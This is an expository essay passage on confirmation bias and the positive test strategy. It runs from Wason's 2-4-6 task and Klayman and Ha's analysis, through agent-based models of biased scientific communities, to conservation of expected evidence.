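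Wason deliberately put his students in the position in the top row, where positive tests can never refute the guess. If his rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the advice to try sets that break your own guess would have failed equally. Sets such as 2, 4, 7 would all have received the expected "no", and only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have revealed the mistake.

In an example from Klayman and Ha, a manufacturer believes that television is the way to advertise its products. If any visual medium works, its television advertisements will keep succeeding, and the manufacturer will discover its mistake only by advertising somewhere it expects to fail. But if only prime-time television works, newspaper and radio advertisements will fail as it expects, and it needs to run more television advertisements to discover its mistake.

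People usually can't tell which of these positions they are in. A forum post, *A simpler way to think about positive test bias*, describes the mistake in Wason's task as a preference for hypotheses that rule out too much, and recommends asking how you could find out whether yours does. That question would have helped Wason's students, but it would not help someone whose guess is too broad.

### How often each kind of test refutes

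A researcher may be able to estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute her hypothesis even without knowing how it relates to the truth. Let p(t) be the proportion of all cases that have the property, and p(h) the proportion that would have it if the hypothesis were true. Let z+ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z− the chance that a negative test does.

The cases that have the property are of two kinds. Some are among those the hypothesis covers, of which a proportion 1 − z+ have the property. The others are among those it does not cover, of which a proportion z− have it. Therefore

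p(t) = p(h)(1 − z+) + (1 − p(h))z−

and rearranging this gives Klayman and Ha's result:

z+ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z−(1 − p(h))/p(h)

They assume that a hypothesis usually predicts about the right number of cases, because few people would take seriously a theory that predicted far too many or too few cases of a disease. If p(h) equals p(t), the 1 and the p(t)/p(h) cancel, and z+ equals z− multiplied by (1 − p(h))/p(h). This factor is 99 for a property that 1 per cent of cases have, so if half of positive tests refute the hypothesis, about one in 200 negative tests will.

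The reason is easier to see with an example in which 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. A hypothesis about its cause predicts that 100 particular people have it, and half of them do.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the hypothesis says are ill | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| People the hypothesis says are healthy | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |

There are 50 mistakes of each kind in the hypothesis's predictions. An investigator who examines the people it picks out will find that half are mistakes, while one who examines everybody else will find only 50 mistakes among 9,900 people.

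She can also find the patients her hypothesis missed by starting with people who are known to be ill and checking whether they have the supposed cause, which half of them will not. Klayman and Ha count this as another form of positive testing, because she is again looking where the effect is present. Meteorologists do both when they study tornadoes, visiting places where the conditions seem right for one and places where somebody has seen one. Wason's students could not use the second method, because he had given them only one set that fitted his rule.

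When a property is rare, successful positive tests are also better evidence. Suppose the hypothesis says that everyone with a certain gene has a disease and nobody else does, and the alternative is that the gene is irrelevant. Finding that a person with the gene is ill has a likelihood ratio of 100, because only 1 per cent of people would be ill if the gene were irrelevant. Finding that a person without it is healthy has a ratio of about 1.01. Someone who began with a probability of 0.3 should go up to 0.98 after the first finding, but stay at about 0.30 after the second. Bayesians similarly explain why a black raven usually supports the law about ravens more than a white shoe does.

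### When negative tests are better

The advantage shifts to negative tests when the property is common. They are more likely to refute a hypothesis that covers at least half of all cases, provided that at least as many cases have the property as the hypothesis covers. Positive tests are more likely to refute a hypothesis that covers at most half of all cases, provided that no more cases have the property than it covers. If the hypothesis covers exactly half of all cases and exactly half have the property, the two kinds of test are equally likely to refute it. For other combinations, which test is better depends on how wrong the hypothesis is.

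If 90 per cent of cases have the property and the hypothesis covers 90 per cent, a negative test is nine times as likely to refute it as a positive test is. Klayman and Ha thought such cases unusual, since people tend to study whatever is less common. They suggest that if 80 per cent of a population had some disease, researchers would start asking who was immune. But researchers do not always know what is common. In 1987 it was reasonable to think that a minority of stars have planets. Astronomers now think that most do, so an astronomer testing a hypothesis about which stars have planets should probably examine the stars that she expects to have none.

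Medicine has many cases of this kind. Suppose somebody claims that patients with a mild illness recover within a week if they take a certain drug and not otherwise, when in fact the drug is useless and 80 per cent of patients recover within a week anyway. Among patients who take the drug, the 20 per cent who don't recover in that time are evidence against the claim. Among patients who don't take it, the 80 per cent who do recover are evidence against it. A doctor who watched only the patients she treated could easily go on believing in the drug.

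Positive tests never refuted the guesses of Wason's students because the guesses were far narrower than his rule. The rule itself was not especially common. Three numbers chosen at random from a large range are in increasing order about one time in six, so a negative test with random numbers would have refuted the guesses about that often. When a guess is only somewhat too narrow, positive tests are usually still more likely to refute it than negative tests are. For example, if 2 per cent of people have a disease and the hypothesis picks out 1 per cent, positive tests are more likely to refute it unless fewer than about 1 in 98 of the people it picks out are healthy.

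All these figures assume that cases are chosen at random, and researchers can often do better. A researcher who suspects exactly where her hypothesis is weak may find a mistake on the first attempt with either kind of test.

Which cases to check also depends on which mistake would do more harm. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check how the people she hires turn out. A health officer dealing with a dangerous infection should re-examine people who tested negative, because a missed case could infect others. Sometimes it is impractical to test the cases expected to fail. A university could find out whether it is rejecting good applicants by admitting some of those it expects to fail, but few would do this, so a university may become too strict without noticing.

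Positive testing can also lead people to run a test whose result has no bearing on the claim. In another of Wason's experiments, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to check the claim that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. They see an E, a K, a 4 and a 7. Most turn over the E and the 4, or only the E. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the claim allows consonants to have even numbers too. Turning over the 7 could refute the claim, because there might be a vowel on the back. People did much better when they had to decide whom to check in a bar where anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

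Mark Snyder's interviewers made a different mistake. To find out whether someone was an extrovert, they tended to choose questions people would normally ask a known extrovert, such as what she would do to liven up a party. This is a poor test because introverts give similar answers. In later studies that offered better questions, people tended to choose ones that would distinguish the two types, and they preferred those that would get a yes if the hypothesis were true. For example, to find out whether someone was an introvert, they would ask whether she was shy, and an extrovert would say no.

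### When no hypothesis is perfect

So far, a single contrary case has been enough to refute a hypothesis. No real theory of schizophrenia, however, will correctly identify every patient, and even the best possible one would make some mistakes. Klayman and Ha therefore also calculated how much a test should be expected to change the researcher's degree of belief that her hypothesis is the best available. For a positive test, the expected change is

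2 × (z+ − e+) × p

where p is her present degree of belief and e+ is the proportion of positive predictions that would fail even for the best hypothesis. The formula for a negative test has the same form. She should choose the kind of test whose chance of failure is furthest above this unavoidable minimum, which for rare properties is again usually the positive one.

She can then learn more from a success than from a failure. Suppose she gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.1 of being the best available, expects nine in ten of its positive predictions to fail, and knows that one in five would fail even if it were the best. By Bayes' theorem, a failure lowers its probability only to about 0.02, while a success raises it to 0.8. Popper did not take this into account when he advised aiming for refutations, because he denied that a success could raise a theory's probability in the relevant sense.

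### Later proofs

*Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (Austerweil and Griffiths, 2011) proves that positive testing is the best possible strategy when each hypothesis predicts exactly one next event in a sequence. Under that condition, it gives the best chance of refuting the current hypothesis and the most information on average.

The part about refutation follows from a simple comparison. Suppose you think the next number after 2, 4, 6 will be 8, and you can ask about one number. Asking about 8 will refute your hypothesis if the next number is anything else, while asking about 11 will refute it only if the next number is 11. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because 11 is one of the numbers other than 8.

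The proof assumes that people predict the next event as a Bayesian would, and that they test the hypothesis they think most probable. Austerweil and Griffiths ran four experiments to check these assumptions. In two of them, a simple Bayesian model matched people's predictions about number sequences. In the other two, changing how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand changed which hypothesis people chose to test. But the proof does not cover Wason's task, because his rule allowed any increasing number to come next.

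Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, considered someone who wants to find the true rule, and not just to test one guess. As in the game of twenty questions, she learns most by asking a question that divides the remaining possibilities in half. If N rules are equally plausible and a number fits y of them but not the other n, her expected uncertainty after asking about it is

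(y ln y + n ln n)/N

which is lowest when y and n are equal. With 32 rules, asking about a number that fits 16 of them always leaves 16. Asking about a number that fits only one will leave 31 rules on 31 occasions out of 32.

If she could think of all 32 rules at once, she would not need to favour positive tests, but people can usually keep only one or a few in mind. If most rules cover fewer than half of all numbers, a random number will probably fit too few rules to divide them evenly. A number that fits the rule she has in mind brings the division closer to half, though perhaps only slightly. For example, if each rule covers a tenth of all numbers, a random number fits about three of the 32 rules, and a number that she knows fits one of them will fit about four. Once she has eliminated enough rules to keep track of the rest, she should switch to numbers that divide them evenly.

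Navarro and Perfors also tried to explain why people's hypotheses tend to be narrow. A good category groups things that are more like each other than like anything else, and it is easier to find a few unusually similar things than many. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 make a good group, but the other numbers from 0 to 9 do not have much in common. To show that this does not depend on the subject matter, they treated the similarity between any two things as random. Small groups then varied more than large ones in how alike their members were, just as the average of a few dice rolls varies more than the average of many. The best groups were therefore mostly small. The worst groups were mostly small too, but people have no reason to remember them.

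This explains why people think of narrow hypotheses, but not why the true hypothesis should be narrow. Wason's students proposed narrow rules for the reason Navarro and Perfors give, and they were wrong because his rule was much broader.

### Choosing a test as a bet

Fenna Poletiek, a psychologist at Leiden University, has argued that trying to confirm a hypothesis and trying to falsify it lead to exactly the same tests. A researcher chooses a test but not its result. If one result would support her hypothesis, some other result must count against it, so she risks refuting it even when she is trying to confirm it. If she tries to refute it and fails, she has found support for it.

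Poletiek and Berndsen (2000), in *Hypothesis testing as risk behaviour with regard to beliefs*, compared choosing a test to choosing a bet. A gambler considers both her chance of winning and how much she would win, and a researcher who wants support for her hypothesis should likewise consider how likely a favourable result is and how much support it would give. Suppose her hypothesis has a 0.3 probability of being true and, if true, would certainly pass either of two tests.

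| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the hypothesis is false | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Overall chance of failing | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the hypothesis after passing | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The hard test is more likely to refute the hypothesis, but gives it much more support if it passes. Someone who wants strong support would therefore choose the same test as someone who wants a refutation. Poletiek (2009), in *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*, finds a similar idea in Popper, who in 1963 proposed measuring a test's severity by probabilities instead of pure logic. On his measure, a test is more severe when the predicted result would be less likely without the hypothesis.

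The argument works less well for a researcher who wants as many successes as possible. She should choose the easy test, which she will pass 86 per cent of the time. If editors and employers count her successes without asking how hard the tests were, the easy test is also better for her career. A researcher may therefore choose bad tests because she wants to appear to have confirmed a theory, though wanting to confirm it does not by itself make her do so.

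### What psychologists say they are testing

Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (2015), in *Why a Confirmation Strategy Dominates Psychological Science*, defended researchers in another way. Popper had in mind laws that hold in every case, but scientists often claim only that something happens in some conditions, for example that smoking gives some smokers lung cancer or that anxiety sometimes makes people perform worse. Looking for a favourable case is the right way to test such claims, because one black swan establishes that some swans are black, while any number of white ones would leave the claim undecided. Popper accepted that such claims can be proved but not refuted, and for that reason did not count an isolated claim that something exists as scientific.

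To find out which kind of claim psychologists test, researchers surveyed academics at six American research universities. Of the 46 who answered, 44 said that showing that a relation sometimes exists was a main or frequent goal of their research. Nineteen said they never aimed to show that a relation always exists, and 35 said they never aimed to show that a relation never exists. Forty-four said they usually took a confirmatory approach, trying to show that a relation occurs in at least one set of conditions.

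In the next part of the survey, 43 people said what they would try to demonstrate if they had to test each of four kinds of claim.

| Claim to test | Would try to show the relation present | Would try to show it absent |
|---|---|---|
| It always occurs | 8 | 35 |
| It sometimes occurs | 39 | 4 |
| It sometimes does not occur | 11 | 32 |
| It never occurs | 41 | 2 |

Most of them would have looked for the observation that could settle each claim. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found this in ordinary participants too. People asked about odd numbers to check whether all the numbers in a set were even, and about even numbers to check whether some were. The table also illustrates Poletiek's point, because confirming that a relation sometimes occurs refutes the claim that it never does.

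Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may not have described their behaviour accurately, and that a sample drawn only from American universities does not represent psychologists worldwide. The survey also offered only two approaches to choose from. Most respondents said they tried to confirm a relation early in a research programme and later looked for conditions where it fails.

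A more serious difficulty is that psychologists usually cannot observe an effect directly, as they could a black swan. They infer it from a difference between groups, which may have arisen by chance or from some other cause, so one favourable study does not settle even a modest claim. Meehl complained that psychologists seek confirmations when they would learn more from refutations. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues reject this complaint, but if Meehl was right that almost any two groups differ at least slightly, then "these variables are sometimes related" was nearly certain before the experiment. A claim so easy to confirm has little content, and the researcher usually wants to conclude something more general.

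### How scientists describe their tests

Scientists' publications might be a better guide than their survey answers. Mizrahi, in *Hypothesis Testing in Scientific Practice*, searched JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals and books, for two groups of terms within ten words of "hypothesis" or "theory". Mizrahi used "consequence", "implication", "entailment" and "refutation" as indicators of deductive reasoning, and "prediction", "forecast", "expectation" and "strong support" as indicators of inductive reasoning.

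The inductive words were significantly more common near "hypothesis" in all three life sciences and all three social sciences he examined, and in statistics. The difference was not significant in astronomy, chemistry, physics or computer science, and the deductive words were more common in mathematics. Near "theory", the inductive words were also more common in physics and astronomy, while the deductive words were more common in anthropology. Some samples differed greatly in size. More than 265,000 biology publications used "hypothesis", but only 104 chemistry publications did.

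These results are weak evidence of whether scientists try to confirm or to falsify, because only the word "refutation" is clearly tied to one of those aims. Popper often wrote about predictions, which Mizrahi counts as inductive, and a scientist who deduces a consequence from a theory may hope that it comes true.

Scientists' descriptions of their work can also be misleading. Physics Today's *Pretending to hypothesize* reports that Rowbottom and Alexander read 100 papers in biomechanics, the study of how bodies move. Of these, 58 per cent were presented as tests of a hypothesis, but only about two thirds of that group were. In the rest, the hypothesis was, or seemed to be, just a way of presenting the results. Their writers may have expected editors to prefer papers in this form.

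### Accepting a negative answer

A positive test can expose a false theory only if the researcher accepts an unfavourable result. Wason told his students yes or no, but an astronomer has to decide whether a blur in a photograph is a planet. Klayman and Ha set aside the question of how people interpret what they find.

In the disease example, half of the people the hypothesis picks out are healthy. Suppose the investigator explains away four out of five of these failures, perhaps by deciding that the patients are in an early stage of the illness. She will then recognise a mistake in one positive test out of ten, instead of one in two. She will still find mistakes far more often than she would with negative tests, so her choice of test was a good one. But after 100 positive tests she will believe that her hypothesis was right about 90 people, although it was right about only 50.

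If she also leaves the remaining ten failures out of her report, her readers will not learn of any failures. Uchino, Thoman and Byerly, as cited by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, examined 23 years of papers in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and found that 91.3 per cent of the studies supported an existing theory. The psychologists may have tested mostly true theories, or chosen tests that false theories would also pass. They may also have run good positive tests, many of which failed, and then explained the failures away or not published them. We cannot use Klayman and Ha's formula to determine which of these happened, because it applies to the tests researchers run, not to the selection they publish.

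## The view that one-sided researchers can make a sound scientific community

A colleague who believes a different theory may still correct a researcher who explains away her failures. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore think the scientific community as a whole needs to be fair, but not each member. Each scientist may argue for a favourite theory, as long as others argue for its rivals and everyone can examine the results. One-sided people may even do better together than fair-minded ones, because fair-minded people with the same evidence would all abandon the same theories at the same time.

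### In defence of stubbornness

Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their theories, but in 1975 he conceded that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress". He thought scientists can discover a theory's worth only if someone defends it tenaciously, and he relied on criticism from other scientists to eliminate the bad theories. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, group him with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that science needs disagreement so that several promising theories get a proper trial. If all scientists chose theories by the same rule, they would change their minds at the same time, and nobody would work on a new theory long enough to solve its early problems.

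Lakatos also allowed scientists to stay with a research programme that was losing to a rival, since programmes sometimes recover. But he expected them to admit how badly it was doing, and he thought journals should reject their papers and funding bodies should refuse them money.

Continental drift is the favourite example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory anyway, and the continents do move. Joseph Priestley was just as stubborn in defending the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things give off, and he was wrong. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that chemistry still benefited, because Priestley gave the old theory every chance to succeed.

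### Kitcher's prize-seekers

Kitcher asks us to imagine that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence, they would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and abandoned it soon afterwards. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some chemists to work on each theory.

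He analyses a simpler case in which chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. Everyone agrees that the first is more promising. Each additional chemist improves a method's chance of success, but by less than the one before. In one version, n chemists using a method succeed with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the highest chance the method could ever have and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed.

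Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.5 for the first method and 0.3 for the second, and k is 0.1. If all choose the better method, they have a 50 per cent chance of finding the structure. The last few dozen add almost nothing to that chance and would be more useful working on the other method.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. While all 100 use the first method, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of winning. The first chemist to switch will be alone on the second method and have a 2.9 per cent chance. Others will follow until 63 chemists are using the first method and 37 the second, when nobody can improve their chance by switching.

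| How the chemists choose | First method | Second method | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone tries to win the prize | 63 | 37 | 79% |
| The best division for the community | 53 | 47 | 79% |

Ambition does not always produce this result. Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them. If the second method needed 30 chemists to reach its full potential, then under another of Kitcher's formulas a chemist who switched to it alone would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of the prize, so no one would switch. If a laboratory of 20 switched together, each member would have a 1.1 per cent chance. Kitcher concludes that science can benefit when laboratory directors are able to take their students with them.

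These chemists all know which method is better, and some choose the other because fewer people are competing on it, so none of them is biased about the evidence. The model therefore supports dividing the work and rewarding people who take the less popular side, but it gives no reason to want scientists to misread their results.

### Reasoning as a way of arguing

The psychologists Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, offer a reason to tolerate bias. They think human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, not for improving one's beliefs by thinking alone. Someone who wants to persuade others mostly looks for arguments for her own side and does not examine them very carefully. But she also needs to avoid being persuaded by bad arguments, so she judges other people's more strictly. If this is right, two people who disagree can each find arguments for their own side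 and check the other's, and the one with the better case will usually convince the other.

In *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, Mercier and Heintz (2013) apply the theory to scientists. They cite an experiment in which Michael Mahoney and a colleague gave Wason's 2-4-6 task to physical scientists, psychologists and Protestant ministers. Fewer than 40 per cent of the scientists found the rule, and many stuck to guesses they had been told were wrong. The ministers seemed better at questioning their own ideas. Mercier and Heintz conclude that scientists reason much as other people do, and that science succeeds because of how its institutions make them argue.

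The theory depends on people being good judges of other people's arguments. The philosopher Maralee Harrell disputes this, citing studies in which people without training had trouble identifying an argument's premises and how they supported its conclusion. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, see a tension between the theory and the evidence used to support it. If reasoning were for persuading, discussion should make people better at defending what they already think, but Mercier and Sperber rely on evidence that people in groups change their minds and often find the right answer.

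Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024) simulated such a debate in *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates*. Two research programmes begin with equal numbers of central arguments, and the simulated scientists, called agents, add arguments that attack or defend them. For example, Wegener could argue that the continents must have drifted apart because they fit together like a jigsaw. An opponent could say that the edges do not match, and Wegener could reply that erosion has changed them. The reply defeats the objection, so the original argument stands. Each agent prefers the programme with more arguments still standing, among those she has heard.

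Communities whose agents were biased towards producing arguments for their own side reached the better programme less often than unbiased communities did. The bias did less harm if all the agents used a common standard to reject weak arguments, or if equal numbers supported each side at the start. So exchanging arguments did not fully correct the bias, even in a model built on Mercier and Sperber's idea of it.

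### How a group can agree too soon

Other models represent experiments instead of arguments. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted one from economics in which a group has to find the better of two options, such as two treatments or two research methods. In the version Gabriel and O'Connor use, option B succeeds 50 per cent of the time and option A 49.9 per cent, but the group doesn't know this.

1. Each agent starts with an opinion about both options, as if she had already seen a few successes and failures of each.
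2. She tests whichever option she thinks better 1,000 times.
3. She tells the agents she is connected to how many of the tests succeeded.
4. Everyone adds the results they have received to their records and recalculates each option's success rate.
5. They repeat this until they all prefer the same option.

A group can settle on A because agents test only the option they prefer. If B has an unlucky run early on and everyone hears about it, they will all switch to A, and nobody will collect the results that would have shown their mistake. If some had not heard about it, they would have kept testing B and eventually won the others over.

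Zollman found in 2010 that groups in which each agent heard from only two others chose correctly more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect, because it took a lot of evidence to change agents' minds. But when he combined few connections with very strong opinions, groups often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. So a group needs its members to disagree long enough to test the options fairly, and then to agree.

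His historical example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients. His stain does not show the relevant bacterium well. Decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found that this bacterium causes most ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The example may not fit the model, though, because doctors seem to have largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer's report. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) points out that hearing less helps only with hard problems. When one option is clearly better, or each test provides a lot of data, well-connected groups rarely go wrong.

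### Moderate and strong confirmation bias

Gabriel and O'Connor added confirmation bias to this model. Before accepting a colleague's result, an agent works out λ, the probability that her present beliefs gave to that result. She then accepts it with probability

λ^t

where t measures how biased she is. If t is 0, she accepts everything. If she thought a result had a 5 per cent chance, she will accept it 22 per cent of the time when t is 0.5, and 5 per cent of the time when t is 1. She always accepts her own results.

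The more biased the agents were, the more often the group ended up agreeing on B. Agents who preferred B were slow to accept evidence against it, so they kept testing it and producing results that could persuade the others.

In this version of the model, agents ignore more than the results that conflict with their beliefs. If an option works about half the time, even the likeliest exact number of successes in 1,000 tests has only about a 2.5 per cent chance. With t at 0.25, an agent would ignore even that result about 60 per cent of the time. Part of the benefit may therefore come from agents learning less from one another, as in Zollman's sparsely connected groups. But bias also helped when Gabriel and O'Connor tried a version in which agents considered only which option a result favoured and how likely they thought that option was to be better.

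The benefit has several limits.

- **Easy problems.** Large groups nearly always succeed anyway. With t at 0.25, groups of four chose correctly 76 per cent of the time and groups of 25 did so 99.7 per cent of the time, so more bias could hardly help the larger groups.
- **Speed.** In a later version of the model, which Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, describe, every unbiased group agreed within 10,000 rounds. With t at 0.75, some groups still had not agreed after 30,000. A group that has to act soon may do better with less bias.
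- **Ignoring evidence completely.** In another version, agents discarded every result they considered too improbable. Some groups then split permanently, with those who preferred A deaf to the evidence for B. When agents discarded all but the likeliest results, this nearly always happened, and fewer of them held the correct belief.

Gabriel and O'Connor say that whether the benefit carries over to real groups is a separate question. In the model, choosing A does little harm, since it fails only one more time in a thousand than B. The agents also count their own failures in full and report every one, which critics of confirmation bias say real researchers don't do. The agents' bias affects only what they accept from others.

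### Copying the theories that look successful

These agents can also easily tell how well an option is doing by counting its successes. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, built a model in which scientists cannot directly see how good their theories are. They ran 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 agents studying an artificial world of three to eight variables. The variables were related in regular ways in some regions of this world, and everywhere else there was only noise.

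Each agent's theory was a small neural network that predicted what the agent would observe. Agents experimented mostly in the areas they had chosen to specialise in, exchanged data and sometimes copied part of another agent's theory. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly agents preferred to copy theories that seemed successful. Agents could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data agents had collected, but Louis and Dubova could also check it against new observations from the part of the world it was meant to explain.

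The agents overestimated their theories even when they did not copy one another, and the problem grew as the world became more complex. One cause was overfitting, which means fitting a theory to the errors in the data as well as to the real pattern. Agents with larger networks could fit their data more closely, which made their theories look better than they were.

Copying successful theories made the overestimation worse. Copying improved the worst theories, since agents replaced bad ideas with better ones, but it made the best theories worse. The stronger the preference for apparent success, the worse the top quarter of theories tended to be, with a correlation of −0.57. Even in communities that were fairly good at recognising which theories were better, the best theories had a typical error of 88, compared with 68 in communities with no preference for successful theories. Agents who copied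 the same few theories came to make similar predictions, which made them less likely to find a better theory.

Louis and Dubova then used a computer search to find the habits that would make theories look most successful, which turned out to be strong copying and the largest networks. Communities with these habits ranked at about the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success, compared with communities whose habits were set at random. A few agents supplied most of the ideas that others copied, and this inequality was about as great as that in citations among real scientists. However, citations are unequal for many reasons, such as older papers having had longer to collect them.

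The model gives another reason to keep rival theories alive, which Louis and Dubova recommend, but it does not show that one-sided researchers are bad for science. It does cast doubt on the idea that a community can let its members be biased and then simply pick the winning theory, because a theory may win by fitting the data its supporters chose to collect. Louis and Dubova caution that their results may have little application to real science. Every agent in a simulation followed the same strategy and could hold only one theory at a time, whereas real scientists use different strategies and may work on several.

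### Rivals, money and failures

In the models of Zollman and of Gabriel and O'Connor, the agents know about two options from the start, and one of them is the better option. But real scientists may not have thought of the right theory yet. Competition between two theories cannot correct an assumption that both sides share, and if a theory has no rival, nobody looks for its faults. When some physicists reported Blondlot's N-rays, others who doubted that the rays existed corrected them.

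Supporters of a rival theory also need jobs and money. Kitcher's chemists move to the less popular method because it offers the same resources and less competition. Louis and Dubova point out that real funding bodies and hiring committees often favour people and projects with a record of success. This would keep researchers on the leading theory even when the community needs some of them elsewhere. Their example is Alzheimer's disease. Researchers concentrated for decades on amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brain, as the main cause, and a string of clinical trials failed. Lakatos's advice to refuse money to a losing programme would make this problem worse, since du Toit would have been an obvious person to refuse.

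Finally, each side has to see the other's failures. Suppose the agents who prefer A share only those sets of 1,000 tests in which A does better than its average. A will then appear to succeed about 51.2 per cent of the time, above B's true rate of 50 per cent, and honest agents who test B will give it up. If B's supporters hide their bad results in the same way, B will again look slightly better, at about 51.3 per cent. One-sided reporting therefore cancels out only if both sides do it equally. Otherwise, the theory whose supporters hide more can win even if it is worse.

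## Whether an experiment can be arranged so that it can only confirm

A Bayesian who wants a theory to succeed cannot design an experiment that can only raise her own confidence in it, as long as she knows how the experiment works and takes account of everything it reveals. She can, however, design an experiment that will probably support the theory, and she can mislead other people by not telling them everything she did.

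### Why the possible results balance

If a theory is true, either it is true and passes a given test, or it is true and fails. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases:

p(h) = p(h and e) + p(h and not-e)

The probability that h and e are both true is the probability of e multiplied by the probability of h given e. The same goes for not-e, so

p(h) = p(h|e) × p(e) + p(h|not-e) × p(not-e)

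The right-hand side, which equals the prior, is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the chance of ending up with it.

The doctor who gave a new drug a 0.3 chance of working can check this. If she tries it on a patient with the serious disease, there is a 0.48 chance of a recovery, which would raise her probability that the drug works to about 0.56, and a 0.52 chance of no recovery, which would lower it to about 0.06. The weighted average is 0.27 + 0.03, or 0.3. If she chose a patient with the mild disease instead, there would be a 0.83 chance of a recovery, but that would raise her probability only to 0.33, while no recovery would lower it to 0.18. The weighted average is again 0.3.

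The rule holds for any number of possible results. Mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called it conservation of expected evidence in a 2007 essay of that name. He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. If the accused had led a wicked life, the court took this as proof of guilt. If she had led a good one, that was proof too, because witches try to seem virtuous. In prison, both fear and calm counted against her. But a good life and a wicked one can't both raise the probability of guilt, because the average probability after learning which she had led would then be higher than the prior. If one is evidence of witchcraft, the other must be evidence against it.

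Two opposite results can both support a theory only if some third result would count against it. This is Popper's complaint about Adler in Bayesian terms. If Adler's theory fits every possible human action equally well, no action supports it.

Yudkowsky concludes that for a true Bayesian "it is impossible to seek evidence that confirms a theory", and that she can only seek to test it. He is right that she cannot plan an experiment that will, on average, make her more confident. But she can still have good reason to expect the result to confirm the theory.

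### Expecting a success

Suppose a researcher gives her theory a probability of 0.9. An experiment will succeed with probability 0.95 if the theory is true and 0.5 if it is false, so she should expect a success about 90 per cent of the time. A success will raise her probability only to about 0.94, while a failure will lower it to about 0.47. The small gain is so much more likely than the large loss that the two balance, and her expected probability after the experiment is still 0.9.

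She can therefore predict that the experiment will probably confirm her theory, even if neither the experiment nor her reasoning is biased. Demski (2019) notes in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that people often misremember the rule as a claim that nobody can predict which way their beliefs will change. Someone who is nearly sure of a universal law should be nearly sure that the next case will fit it and make her slightly more confident.

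The rule also applies only to a person's own probabilities. Suppose a colleague accepts the researcher's figures for the experiment but gives the theory a probability of 0.3. A success would raise his probability to about 0.45, and a failure would lower it to about 0.04. Since she thinks a success very likely, she expects his probability to rise to 0.41 on average. He thinks a success only 64 per cent likely, and expects her probability to fall from 0.9 to about 0.77 on average. Both are reasoning correctly. She can therefore sensibly run the experiment to convince him, though not to make herself more confident.

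### Choosing one-sided sources

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone trying to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018), Salow argues that this plan cannot work for someone who follows it knowingly and responds correctly to her evidence. He counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if the person conducting it can expect it, on average, to increase the support for that claim.

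Suppose someone who believes in evolution reads a creationist book instead of a biology textbook. She knew when she chose it that it would contain facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory, so her opinion should already allow for them. She should become less confident of evolution only if the facts are more awkward than she expected, and more confident if they are less awkward. A juror who has heard only the prosecution is in the same position, because a prosecutor can usually find something that makes even an innocent defendant look bad. Asking a friend to tell you if you are popular and to say nothing if you are not doesn't work either, because you can infer the answer from his silence.

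Demski used to ignore the arguments of anyone who was plainly arguing for one side, and now considers that a mistake too. A mathematical proof is still valid if its author never looked for a disproof. For weaker arguments, Demski recommends estimating how good a case you would expect from a one-sided advocate, and changing your mind only to the extent that the actual case is better or worse than expected.

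Demski also points out that a test can support a claim even if it could never have produced a definite "no", as long as it could have produced nothing. For example, a fossil can show that an animal once lived in a region, though no fossil could show that it did not. A search that finds no fossils counts against the animal's having lived there, though perhaps only slightly if fossils are rare.

Salow's argument does not cover people who lose evidence or misjudge it. You could ask a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular, and then forget that you asked. You could print the arguments for one side in a clean typeface and those for the other in Comic Sans. A researcher who forgets her failures sooner than her successes may become steadily more confident without planning to.

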